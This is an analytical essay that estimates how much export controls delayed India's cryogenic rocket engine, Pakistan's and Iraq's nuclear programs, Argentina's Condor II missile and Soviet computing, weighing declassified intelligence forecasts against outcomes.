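The refusal could still have delayed the flight by disrupting deliveries. Down To Earth's *Cosmic advances*, which appeared after the renegotiation, gives 1996–97 as the new date for the first launch, with Russian engines arriving from 1996, so ISRO's planners expected the episode to delay the launch by about a year. The other four or five years of delay came later. The refusal may have caused some of that delay, since the two sides renegotiated the contract again in dollars, and two former ISRO officials quoted in Frontline say the stages came "not without some delay". But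 Russia's economy was collapsing, and it might have delivered late under the original contract too.

The late deliveries of Russian stages held up the launch only if the rest of the rocket, including its boosters and electronics, was ready before they arrived, and evidence of when it was ready is missing. Given ISRO's record, it is quite believable that a Russian stage sat in storage while ISRO finished the boosters. One engineer told India Environment Portal that an earlier Indian rocket, the ASLV, had slipped by more than seven years because ISRO misjudged its strap-on boosters, a technology that had looked simple. Money was probably not the obstacle, as FlightGlobal reported that the GSLV was taking almost half of India's space budget in 1995–96.

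### How late was India's own engine?

The refusal more directly affected a different milestone, the first successful flight of an Indian-built cryogenic stage. In April 1994, India approved a new project to build one. The first flight, in April 2010, ended in the Bay of Bengal after the cryogenic engine failed to perform as expected, Deccan Herald reported. The second succeeded on 5 January 2014, nearly twenty years after the project began.

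Officials had expected a much shorter delay. In September 1993, India Environment Portal reported, the government thought it could limit the delay to the GSLV to two or three years, and ISRO officials believed a fully Indian launch was possible by 1997. Most outside experts thought such a launch was unlikely before the early 2000s. The government and ISRO, which had the most to lose from admitting a long delay, gave the shortest estimates, but even the outside experts were too optimistic.

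To estimate the delay, an analyst must decide how long ISRO would have taken with Russian help. ISRO planned on six years, which from January 1991 gives 1997. But agencies usually plan optimistically, and ISRO had a reason to make importing look quick. Two comparisons in India Environment Portal's article suggest it would have taken longer. Japan's Mitsubishi needed ten years to develop an operational cryogenic engine with American technology under licence. If the engine had slipped by seven years, as ISRO's ASLV did, the six-year plan would have taken thirteen.

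With the Viking engine, by contrast, the supplier did hand over the technology to ISRO. About 35 Indian engineers did a combined 100 years of work in France, and ISRO turned the design into its Vikas engine. ISRO acquired the technology in the mid-1970s, but the first rocket to use the engine was not due to fly until late 1993, about eighteen years later.

| Assumed time with Russian technology | Indian stage flies | Delay to the 2010 attempt | Delay to the 2014 success |
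|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years: ISRO's plan | 1997 | 13 years | 17 years |
| 10 years: Mitsubishi under licence | 2001 | 9 years | 13 years |
| 13 years: ISRO's plan plus a slip like the ASLV's | 2004 | 6 years | 10 years |
| 18 years: Viking technology to first flight | 2009 | 1 year | 5 years |

The first row overstates the delay caused by the refusal, because an upper stage cannot fly before the rocket beneath it, and the GSLV was not ready until 2001. An Indian stage finished in 1997 would have waited four years for a rocket, unless the refusal also caused most of the GSLV's lateness. The last row probably understates the delay, because the Vikas engine had to wait for a rocket that the government approved only in 1982. The two middle rows cover a delay of roughly six to thirteen years. The lower half of that range compares first attempt with first attempt, which is fairer if a supplied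 stage might also have failed on its first flight.

ISRO's original estimates provide a partial check. ISRO expected the project to take fifteen years alone and six with imports, a difference of nine years, and it made those estimates before it could adjust them to fit what happened later. The fifteen-year estimate was also fairly accurate, since the first attempt came sixteen years after the 1994 approval.

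The arrest of S. Nambi Narayanan, a senior ISRO propulsion engineer, may also account for some of the delay. Police arrested him on spying charges in November 1994. He spent 50 days in prison, and the Supreme Court cleared him in 1998. In Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project*, he says the arrest delayed later versions of the GSLV by several years. He is not a neutral judge of his own importance, but losing a leading engineer could certainly damage a project. If he would have been arrested even had Russia supplied the technology, most of the time lost to the arrest should not be attributed to the denial. Some of it should be if Russian specialists would have helped the program cope without him.

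Even a ten-year delay to the engine delayed India's satellites very little, because India kept paying foreign companies to launch its two-tonne satellites, as it had before. India lost money and a share of the launch business because of the refusal. The wait was longer still for a rocket that could launch India's heavier satellites. When the Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined the country's launch services, the Indian-built GSLV could carry satellites of about 2,000 kilograms, but India was still buying launches for those of more than 3,000.

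It is also unclear whether the refusal delayed Indian missiles, which American officials said they were worried about. The Week points out that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, and The Wire explains that such an engine takes days to fuel and load, which makes it useless for a weapon that must be ready at short notice. According to Frontline, officials reasoned that learning to integrate rocket stages would help with long-range missiles. That is possible, but India already had a four-stage rocket in 1993. The delay to Indian missiles may well have been close to zero.

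The choice of program and milestone also affects the verdict on the regime as a whole. Baskaran (2002), in *Export Control Regimes and India's Space and Missile Programmes*, found the MTCR increasingly ineffective against India, although an Indian cryogenic stage would not fly successfully for another twelve years. His conclusion is easier to accept for the missile program, which he also studied.

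### Does denial speed up domestic development?

Critics of export controls often argue that a refusal leaves a country stronger by making it develop the technology itself. Deccan Chronicle makes a mild version of this argument, writing that the curbs set back several ISRO programs but also "prodded scientists" into starting work on an Indian cryogenic stage in 1994.

The sequence of events suggests that the denial did little to prompt India's own engine program. The government had approved an Indian cryogenic engine in November 1990, before the Soviet contract existed, and ISRO had been testing small ones since the late 1980s. According to The Wire, ISRO abandoned its own program, begun in 1986, for the foreign partnership. ISRO's 1994 effort was largely a return to a plan that the import had displaced.

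This suggests that the offer did some of the harm, because a buyer that expects a sale stops working on the alternative. If the Soviet Union had refused from the start, and ISRO had pressed on with the engine approved in November 1990, its fifteen-year estimate would have given a finish date of late 2005. Counting from the restart in April 1994 gives 2009. On these figures, the offer and its withdrawal delayed India over three years longer than a flat refusal would have, minus whatever time India saved by having the Russian drawings and sending engineers to Glavkosmos.

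The spur argument also tends to conflate the claim that India has its own engine because of the refusal with the claim that India had it sooner because of the refusal. On the first, India would probably have had domestic production either way, because the Soviet contract was meant to end in an Indian-built copy of the stage. The second would be true only if ISRO had needed more than 23 years to absorb the Russian technology, and even the slowest row in the table allows only 18.

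A more defensible version of the spur argument is that engineers who solve a problem themselves understand it better and do the next job faster. In *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, Prasad, Jishnu and Girish Kumar describe a "black box" problem, in which a country receives a complex technology but cannot understand or adapt it. The seven finished Russian stages were close to black boxes, since they let the GSLV fly without teaching ISRO how to build its own. If this version is right, ISRO should have developed its next, larger cryogenic engine faster than agencies that had licensed their first engine developed their second. The date of ISRO's first engine doesn't test this, so the comparison would be worth making.

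To show that a refusal sped up development, a historian would need evidence that money and staff rose after it and would not have risen otherwise. Budgets and minutes from before the refusal matter most. Some governments want domestic technology for its own sake. Adler's *State Institutions, Ideology, and Autonomous Technological Development* examines how Argentina and Brazil pursued some independence in computers and nuclear energy and, as its title indicates, looks for the reasons in domestic institutions and ideas. A country with such a policy will start domestic projects after a refusal, but it would have started many of them anyway.

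A refusal that speeds up domestic work can still delay the project overall. If a government responds to a refusal by doubling the budget and cuts a fifteen-year domestic project to ten years, the country still gets the technology four years later than if it had imported it in six.

### When governments change the pace

*Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) shows that governments often do not want a project finished as soon as possible, although an engineer's schedule assumes they do. Koch identified the decisions to speed up in every known nuclear weapons program and modelled when governments make them. Foreign threats help explain why a state starts a program, but she finds that its pace depends much more on domestic institutions. Governments were less likely to accelerate if they had weak civilian control over the military, and more likely to if their nuclear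 agencies were more independent.

Koch finds that Pakistan decided to speed up its program in 1975 and again in 1977. It produced highly enriched uranium in 1983. In 1989 its leaders slowed the program because they thought they had enough to deter an attack, and possibly also to reassure the United States. The two accelerations came just as suppliers were becoming stricter, so the refusals slowed the program while the extra effort sped it up. If the refusals caused the extra effort, the delay they produced is smaller than the time lost on the refused equipment. If Pakistan would have accelerated anyway, the refusals delayed the program by the full time lost, less any slack.

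Such decisions are hard to date because leaders make them in secret and their results appear only years later. Koch compares a weapons program to a heavy lorry that keeps turning for several seconds after the driver moves the wheel. If a program slows two years after a refusal, the cause may be the refusal or an earlier decision.

Koch's 2019 article, *Frustration and Delay*, examines the secondary effects of supply-side controls, which go beyond the missing item. A refusal may use up a leader's patience or give rivals of the nuclear agency an argument for cutting its budget. Her later book adds that international constraints on nuclear programs grew tighter from 1965 and again from 1975, and that leaders took them into account when deciding whether to continue. If so, critical-path reasoning can understate the effect of controls. A refusal whose delay falls entirely within the schedule's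 slack does not postpone the project's completion, but it may still persuade a president that the project is not worth the trouble.

### Condor II was cancelled, not delayed

Argentina's Condor II missile project ended with a decision of that sort. Argentina developed the missile in the 1980s with Egyptian and Iraqi backing and help from European companies, and planned a range of about 1,000 kilometres. The United States pressed suppliers to stop helping and Argentina to give up the missile. President Carlos Menem's government cancelled it in the early 1990s, and Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993.

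This makes it a case of prevention, like Taiwan's nuclear program, but delay may have contributed to the cancellation. Menem took office in 1989, wanting good relations with the United States. If refusals in the late 1980s kept the missile unfinished until then, a delay of two or three years helped end the project permanently. If a lack of money had kept the missile far from completion, the refusals made no difference to what Menem inherited. To choose between these accounts, a historian would have to establish how much work remained in 1989 and what was holding it up. The Indian case raises the same question.

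In the cryogenic case, the United States bought off the seller, but India still wanted an engine. In Argentina, American pressure changed the buyer's mind. Pressure on a seller is likely to delay a program, since the buyer will keep looking for another way, while successful pressure on a buyer prevents it.

Stopping Argentina did not necessarily stop its partners, who could look for other suppliers. Ellis (2001) argues in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that traditional nonproliferation measures have had little effect on sales by Russia, China and North Korea, though they may sometimes slow a weapons program or make it more expensive.

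### Iraq and the smallest change to history

The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq's nuclear program before it was finished. The IAEA and others then tried to estimate when Iraq would have had a bomb if it had been left alone. The agency concluded that Iraq had been at or close to success in several areas, including electromagnetic enrichment, early work on centrifuges and the explosive package of a weapon. Estimates of the remaining time ranged from about a year to several years.

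"Left alone" can mean two different things, and each needs its own date. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq would have kept its foreign suppliers and continued at its previous pace, with no great urgency. If he had invaded and no war had followed, the United Nations embargo imposed that month would have left Iraq with few suppliers, while it worked to a deadline on the crash program it began after the invasion to make a single bomb from reactor fuel.

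Hymans's rule is that a counterfactual should change as little history as possible, because the fewer events an analyst rewrites, the more of the real record can still serve as evidence. Removing the invasion is a larger change than it first appears. It alters one man's decision, but that decision affected Iraq's debts, its oil income and its relations with every supplier.

Both versions of the question concern the effect of the war, not of supplier denial. An estimate that Iraq was two years from a bomb in 1991 doesn't show how far along it would have been with stricter export controls, or with none, so analysts who quote it as evidence that controls had failed, or had nearly worked, are misusing it.

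Hymans's rule also applies directly to supply. The smallest useful change is to remove one transaction. For example, if the German government had stopped the engineers who helped Iraq with centrifuges, Iraq's centrifuge work would have suffered badly. But Iraq was also enriching uranium electromagnetically, and if that route would have produced the material for the first bomb, the centrifuges were not on the critical path. Stopping the engineers might then not have delayed the first bomb at all, though it would have slowed the production of later ones.

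Removing all of Iraq's foreign purchases would have delayed its bomb program much more, because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, Western companies had supplied large quantities of material, equipment and technology. But to estimate what the stricter rules of 1992 would have done ten years earlier, an analyst must imagine several governments enforcing laws they had not written, against a country that some of them were supporting in its war with Iran. That changes so much history that the real record is of little help in estimating when Iraq would have built a bomb. Analysts can estimate the delay from one refused sale with some confidence, but governments usually want to know the effect of the whole system of controls.

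## Declassified intelligence estimates

Intelligence agencies often forecast when a whole program could finish, which histories of single refused items seldom do. If American analysts wrote in 1975 that Pakistan could have a bomb by 1978, and suppliers then cut Pakistan off, 1978 might serve as T(supplied), the date Pakistan would have finished with the goods. As with ISRO's original estimates, nobody could have adjusted the forecast to fit what happened later. Subtracting the forecast date from the actual date should give the delay. For Pakistan the result is 6 to 12 years, but most of those years could have causes other than supplier denial.

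### An earliest date is not a forecast

The main American documents of this kind are National Intelligence Estimates, which a Wilson Center article calls the most authoritative product of US intelligence analysis. A "special" estimate deals with one pressing question, and a "memorandum to holders" updates an estimate that officials already have.

In December 1975, one of these memoranda gave the "earliest technical feasible date" on which each of eight countries could have a nuclear device. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), the analysts meant an "unweaponized" device, one that need not fit a bomber or a missile. It would need about ten kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium.

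A country can meet its earliest feasible date for a bomb only if nothing goes wrong, but a forecast must allow for setbacks and for the chance that the government never decides to build one. Suppose a program needs a plant, enough material and a working design, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready on time. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three will be ready on time is 34 per cent. If there is also only an even chance that the government wants a bomb, the country has about a one in six chance of meeting the earliest date.

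| Country | Earliest feasible date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1976–78 | Bomb in 1979 |
| Pakistan | 1978 | Bomb in 1990, by Kroenig's dating |
| Taiwan | 1978 | No bomb; program ended in 1976 |
| Argentina | 1978 | No bomb |
| South Korea | 1979 | No bomb; gave up in 1978 |
| Brazil | 1980 | No bomb; gave up in 1990 |
| Yugoslavia | 1980 | No bomb; gave up in 1987 |
| Iran | 1982 | No bomb by 2012, when Hymans counted its project as still open |

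The outcomes come from Hymans, Kroenig, and Jo and Gartzke. By 2012 only two of the eight countries had built a bomb. According to Hymans, Argentina, Brazil and Iran had no weapons project in 1975, so the analysts were estimating dates for bombs that those countries were not building. If a country never builds a bomb, its "delay" past the earliest feasible date grows by a year every year.

The analysts did best on South Africa, which was one to three years later than they estimated. It was also the only one of the eight countries for which they considered enriched uranium, and they assumed plutonium for the rest.

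The list can also miss routes that a country takes after it is refused supplies, as Argentina's case shows. In 1978 the United States stopped selling enriched uranium to countries that would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Argentina began building its own enrichment plant. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) reports that American intelligence learned of a secret site in 1981. By 1985 analysts were satisfied that Argentina had no weapons program, although it had more of the technology for one than before the refusal.

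### Pakistan's changing date

In August 1974, three months after India's nuclear explosion, American analysts expected Pakistan to try for a weapon. They expected it to have one no earlier than 1980, and only with "extensive foreign assistance". In December 1975 they gave 1978 as the earliest date, if Pakistan had a reprocessing plant, which it had been negotiating to buy from a French firm since 1973. An unweaponized device takes less work than a usable weapon, and this may explain part of the two-year change.

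Both dates assumed a plutonium bomb. The analysts knew that a country might secretly enrich uranium with centrifuges, but they thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could do so without American intelligence detecting signs of it. They had expected China to start with plutonium too, but China's first bomb, in 1964, used enriched uranium.

France was losing confidence in its customer and proposed changing the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used in a weapon. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had seized power in 1977, refused. This convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they withdrew from the contract in 1978.

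In a study from April of that year, shortly before the French decision, CIA analysts thought that the odds of any Pakistani explosive program would "sharply diminish" if France withheld the plant, and that Pakistan could need five years to build a crude plant of its own. They also thought scarce know-how, money problems, fear of India and political uncertainty might keep Pakistan from going nuclear for "the next decade or longer". The study did not consider centrifuges, although Khan's buyers were already making good progress.

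By January 1979 the analysts knew about Pakistan's centrifuges. They thought Pakistan could have a single plutonium device by 1982 and enough enriched uranium for a test by 1983, although 1984 was "more likely". Their dates had moved several years closer in nine months because they had discovered an existing program, not because Pakistan had sped up.

Oddly, the study that missed the centrifuges came nearest to Kroenig's date. A decade from April 1978 is 1988, only two years before 1990.

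American estimates of when Pakistan could test a nuclear device hardly changed over the next few years. State Department analysts wrote in June 1981 that Pakistan could probably build a workable device already but was unlikely to have the material for a test until 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Three months later, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Indian Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan* (1981) judged that Pakistan was on pace to test in late 1982 or 1983. According to a July 1982 estimate, Pakistan could produce five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986, and the same number of plutonium weapons. Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, calls this "highly exaggerated" because Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987.

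### The campaign against Pakistan's suppliers

In 1978, British customs officials noticed Pakistan's suspicious attempts to buy inverters from the British operations of an American firm. Inverters are electrical devices that run centrifuge motors at the right frequency. They also have ordinary uses, and the suppliers' list of restricted nuclear goods did not cover them. Britain banned their export, but too late to stop a shipment, and Pakistan soon learned to copy them.

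In early November 1978 Britain asked other governments to ban inverter exports too, and the United States asked twelve governments to help keep Pakistan from finishing the French reprocessing plant by itself. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) describes the replies, which were mostly polite. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made large purchases there. Sweden worried about how to control goods that were not on any list. The United States held off approaching Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, which might have been able to make inverters, because it feared that some of them would not cooperate or might tell Pakistan.

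In December 1978 the CIA warned that the suppliers' "best efforts" had not been enough and that Pakistan might get the main parts it still lacked. In January 1979 it added that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology, so export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program. This assessment was too pessimistic, because Khan did not have the Dutch designs for stopping the centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed, and his engineers had to solve that problem themselves.

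Some allies also had commercial reasons to resist tighter export controls. In August 1979 Douglas Hurd, a British Foreign Office minister, answered a request for more controls on centrifuge goods by stressing that Britain's economy required keeping export controls to a minimum. He also wrote that officials had to consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere (*Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959*, 2023). When the American envoy Gerard Smith toured European capitals that November, he found "little enthusiasm" for taking as hard a line as Washington.

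The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a month later made Pakistan an important ally, and the United States eased its direct pressure on Zia. But it kept up the pressure on suppliers, and by August 1981 it had made about 300 demarches (formal diplomatic approaches) to foreign governments.

### Subtracting the forecast from the outcome

Anyone who wants to credit this campaign with a large delay can compare the early American dates with Kroenig's date for Pakistan's first weapon.

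| Estimate | Date given for Pakistan | Milestone | Years before 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | Not before 1980 | Nuclear weapons | 10 |
| December 1975 | As early as 1978 | Unweaponized device | 12 |
| January 1979 | 1982 | One plutonium device | 8 |
| January 1979 | 1983, more likely 1984 | Enough enriched uranium for a test | 7 or 6 |

The 12-year gap looks the most like a measure of the delay caused by denial, because the 1975 analysts assumed that Pakistan would have a reprocessing plant, which France then refused to supply. But Pakistan would almost certainly have missed the 1978 date even with French help. In mid-1977 the press reported that France had so far handed over mostly blueprints. Pakistan would also have had to divert spent fuel from an internationally inspected power reactor in Karachi without the inspectors stopping the work.

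The refusal badly set back the plutonium route. The National Security Archive cites a description of the abandoned French plant as an "empty shell", which it remained for decades. But Pakistan was also enriching uranium, and by the Archive's account it had enough for a weapon by 1983. Suppose, for illustration, that the French plant would have given Pakistan enough plutonium for a bomb in 1981. Losing the plant would then have delayed Pakistan's bomb material by two years, until the uranium was ready. If the plant would not have produced enough plutonium before 1983, losing it caused no delay.

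The 10-year gap from the 1974 estimate has a different problem. The estimate predicted a bomb only if Pakistan got extensive foreign help, which it did. Pakistan had Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, and Burr reports CIA evidence that China may have supplied a fairly complete package of proven weapon designs. Because both the predicted and actual programs included foreign help, the gap can't show what Pakistan would have gained from more help.

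The January 1979 forecasts took account of the centrifuges. How accurate the forecasts were depends almost entirely on which milestone they are judged by. The table below compares the date of each milestone with 1984, the year the analysts thought more likely for uranium.

| Milestone in Pakistan | Year | Years after 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon | 1983 | −1 |
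| Barely one weapon, in Burr's judgment | 1987 | 3 |
| First weapon, by Kroenig's dating | 1990 | 6 |
| Weapon a fighter jet could deliver | 1995 | 11 |
| First nuclear test | 1998 | 14 |

The analysts were forecasting when Pakistan would have enough uranium, so the first row is the fair comparison, and it shows they were about right. But the 1983 date is not certain. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), wrote that Pakistan was enriching uranium to weapons level after overcoming an important "hurdle", which could mean that it reached that level later than 1983.

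Politics may account for many of the years between Pakistan having the uranium and having a weapon. In December 1982 President Reagan asked Zia not to assemble or test a nuclear device, and in 1984 he added a limit on enrichment. Zia broke that limit, but he had good reason to stop short of a test. Pakistan was receiving American aid and F-16 fighters, and Burr (2019) writes in *Maintain Impediments* that Washington had begun in mid-1979 to treat a test as the only step that would bring a tough response. Pakistan's foreign minister had also told the Americans that the value of a nuclear capability lay in having it, not in using it, and a government that thinks this way can wait to assemble a bomb even if it has every part.

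In 1982 Pakistani agents were trying to buy metal hemispheres for a bomb core and X-ray equipment used in weapons tests from abroad. Any refusal to supply those goods may still have slowed the weapon after the uranium was ready. The 6-year gap includes any such delay, along with the effects of Zia's caution and the ordinary work of making a bomb that an aircraft can carry.

Applying the same subtraction to the Soviet Union gives an absurd answer. American agencies thought a Soviet bomb was most likely in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, while Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, expected it to take twenty years. The Soviet Union succeeded in 1949. If the gap between forecast and outcome measured the effect of denial, American secrecy would have sped up the Soviet bomb by four years, or by sixteen if Groves's guess is counted from 1945.

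### An official figure of two years

The declassified record contains one direct official estimate of the delay. On 14 August 1981, Richard Williamson of ACDA sent the intelligence agencies a memorandum on the supplier campaign. *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981) put the cumulative delay to Pakistan's enrichment program at about two years. The delay in reprocessing was harder to assess but probably smaller.

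Williamson described how the campaign was supposed to delay Pakistan. The country had few skilled engineers and managers, and if it could not buy custom-made parts abroad, they would have to make the parts at home instead of doing other work. Refusals would also force Pakistani buyers to work through front companies in several countries, which took longer and cost more.

He supported this with individual cases. France stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows that Pakistan had ordered from a French firm. Switzerland seized about 500 centrifuge rotors, the first shipment of an order for some 6,500. If each rotor was for one machine, the full order would have been enough for more machines than Kemp's hypothetical bomb plant had. A shortage of zirconium alloy had almost stopped Pakistan from making reactor fuel outside international inspection. Williamson conceded that the controls had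 not been a serious obstacle in most other areas, including the plant that prepared uranium gas for the centrifuges.

The two-year estimate is hard to check because Williamson did not explain how he calculated it or when Pakistan would otherwise have finished. Only 33 months had passed since the first demarches, so if Pakistan had already lost two years, it had made about nine months' progress. That is possible if one missing part held up everything else, but it seems slow for a program that was building a large plant. Williamson may have included delays he expected later. The Swiss had only recently seized the rotors, for example, so most of the effect was still to come.

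The intelligence forecasts also fail to show a two-year slip. In January 1979, analysts expected Pakistan to have enough uranium for a test in 1983 or 1984. In September 1981, they still expected a test in late 1982 or 1983. If controls had delayed the program by two years in between, the date should have moved to 1985 or 1986. The analysts are unlikely to have allowed for this delay in advance, because in January 1979 they thought controls would hardly matter. The controls may still have caused a two-year delay if the rest of the program went faster than expected. By June 1982 the CIA was revising its date for Pakistan's bomb material, apparently to a later one, which might be a delayed sign of the same problems.

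If Williamson's figure is right, without supplier denial Pakistan would have had enough uranium for a weapon in about 1981, two years earlier than it did. Denial probably delayed the first possible test by the full two years, because the State Department thought in June 1981 that Pakistan could already build a device and was waiting for material. It may not have delayed the weapon of 1990 at all, since Zia might have held back for political reasons even with the uranium.

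The September 1981 estimate also considers what would happen if India bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant. It says that Pakistan's difficulty in getting what it needed to rebuild the plant would probably prevent it from producing highly enriched uranium for several years. Because this judgment is about rebuilding a destroyed plant, it cannot confirm Williamson's figure. It does suggest that the intelligence agencies, and not only ACDA, believed in 1981 that Pakistan still depended heavily on parts it could not easily replace.

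### How often the estimates are right

Researchers who have checked American nuclear estimates against outcomes disagree even about the direction of the errors. *Misestimation*, by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, is the best known of these studies. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, mainly because of policy. A later count, reported by the journalist Geoff Koch in *Weapons grade*, classed nine of sixteen programs as overestimated, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran.

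Montgomery's explanation is that estimates "seem to track policy closely". His example is North Korea, where American warnings about a secret enrichment program grew louder as relations worsened in the early 2000s. In 2010 he thought the warnings were dubious, but by December of that year North Korea had disclosed a centrifuge plant. The disclosure makes North Korea a weaker example of an overestimate, although it does not prove that the dates in the earlier warnings were right.

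Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He reports in an article for Good Authority that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. On those figures, less than 1 per cent of all British and American estimates would be overestimates.

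Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery gave each program one verdict. A researcher who scores every estimate separately will find many easy successes, such as correct statements that a country wasn't building a bomb. Estimates of a single program can also be wrong in both directions. The CIA underestimated Pakistan's program in April 1978, when it missed the centrifuges, and overestimated it in 1982, when it expected ten or more weapons by the end of 1986.

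Subtracting forecast dates from actual dates overstates the effect of denial if the forecasts are usually too early, and understates it if they are usually too late. Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for programs that imported a lot, which are the programs that supplier denial is meant to slow.

The most detailed statistics come from Nicholas Miller, but they cover whether countries intended to get nuclear weapons, not how long supplier denial delays weapons programs. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of intent from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80 per cent were right. The share rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent in 1960, which Miller credits to analysts learning from their early mistakes. The paper's online appendix adds that 89 per cent of the testable judgments in the 1974 estimate were correct.

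An analyst can score well on this test without being good at predicting dates, because most of the assessments were about whether something would happen within ten years. When analysts predicted a narrower period, they were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, after adjusting for differences between the countries. Miller also left out about a fifth of all assessments because they used words such as "could" or "might", which no outcome can prove wrong. The 1975 claim that Pakistan could have a weapon as early as 1978 is worded this way.

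Some estimates were right for reasons that had little to do with supply. In a declassified report, the CIA judged it "highly unlikely" that Libya could build nuclear weapons within ten years because of poor leadership, incoherent planning and a lack of trained people. Libya never got a bomb, and the CIA's reasons are similar to Hymans's.

### Agencies that assess their own work

ACDA had started nearly all of the demarches whose effect Williamson was measuring, so it had an obvious reason to find that they had succeeded. The intelligence agencies had asked the State Department's intelligence bureau for the report, but ACDA wrote it instead, on the ground that the campaign was mostly its own. The intelligence agencies were not neutral readers either, since they had supplied the tips for the demarches and worked with ACDA every day. In Williamson's favour, the memorandum was secret and admitted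 several failures, which a report written purely to advertise the campaign would probably have left out.

Intelligence analysts also have a reason to prefer early dates. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a study of American analysis of the Soviet Union, explains that analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They believed that underestimating a threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean buying too much insurance. If analysts treated Pakistan the same way, their forecast dates were too early, and even a program that nothing had delayed would look late.

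Official outcome dates can be too late. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. The administration did not want to lose the aid, which also helped Pakistan support the Afghan resistance. In July 1986, a month after Adelman wrote that Pakistan had uranium enriched enough for "one or more" devices, a State Department briefing book stated that Pakistan did not possess one. Reagan certified this in 1986 and again in 1987. The statement may have been literally true if the parts were not yet assembled, but officials had a strong reason not to look for an earlier date. Forecasts that are too early and official outcome dates that are too late both widen the gap between forecast and outcome, so attributing the whole gap to export controls would overstate their effect.

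More complete documents could settle some of this. Censors removed large parts of the 1982 estimate before its release, and Burr wrote in 2019 that it was still unclear how and when the Carter administration learned of Khan's espionage. Dawn reported that he also said a 1978 American report that might contain information about Khan was missing, and that he feared someone had destroyed it. It is unclear whether the demarches continued at the same pace after the early 1980s. If they became less frequent, the two-year figure may describe the campaign at its strongest. The most useful find would be the calculation behind that figure, or a version of the intelligence agencies' study of Pakistan that showed whether they accepted it.

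## Cold War estimates of the Soviet technology gap

Analysts could estimate the Soviet lag in computers by matching an American machine with a Soviet one that did the same job and counting the years between their delivery dates. Because both machines had usually been delivered already, these estimates are firmer than forecasts of when Pakistan would get the bomb. But they measure how far the Soviets lagged, which is not the same as how long CoCom's embargo delayed them.

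### How the CIA dated the gap

IBM began delivering its System/360 mainframe computers in about 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies copied the design in a family of computers called Ryad, which first went into production in 1972, about seven years later. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) also estimated that the bloc was about seven years behind in the mid-1970s.

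The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) covered the whole field, mostly by comparing the first deliveries of equivalent civilian products.

| Product | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| High-performance disk drives | About 10 |
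| Magnetic tape drives | 18 |

The supercomputer figure is a minimum because the Soviet Union did not yet have a supercomputer. An American company delivered the first one in 1976, and the analysts thought the Soviet Union could not have an equivalent before 1985.

The analysts calculated the tape figure differently. The Soviet bloc's best tape drives in 1984 matched ones that IBM had released in 1966, so the analysts subtracted 1966 from 1984. They did not use the year the bloc first made such a drive, which may have been much earlier.

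These two calculations can give very different answers for the same industry. When the first Ryad appeared in 1972, both would have put the bloc seven years behind. The second generation, copied from an IBM line of about 1970, arrived in about 1977. Just before then, the American design that the bloc's mainframes followed was twelve years old, and the new machines brought that figure back to seven. This helps explain two CIA estimates that seem to conflict. In 1980 the CIA predicted that the bloc would be using early-1970s technology in the late 1980s, a gap of some fifteen years, but in 1985 it reported a mainframe lag of seven to eight years. The prediction was about the machines in use, while the 1985 figure was based on when new machines first appeared.

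The analysts also had to decide which American product each Soviet one matched. The SM-4 minicomputer may originally have been a copy of one American model, which would make it five years late, but by the early 1980s it was a copy of a newer model and only four years late.

### Prototypes, first deliveries and volume production

Soviet announcements and prototypes were poor guides to when customers would get a machine. Soviet sources mentioned a fast computer called Elbrus-2 as early as 1977, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had produced one. The CIA's 1980 study gives prototype and production dates, many of them estimates, for fourteen Ryad models. Production followed the prototype by one to four years, averaging about two. Comparing a Soviet prototype with an American delivery would therefore make the lag look about two years too short.

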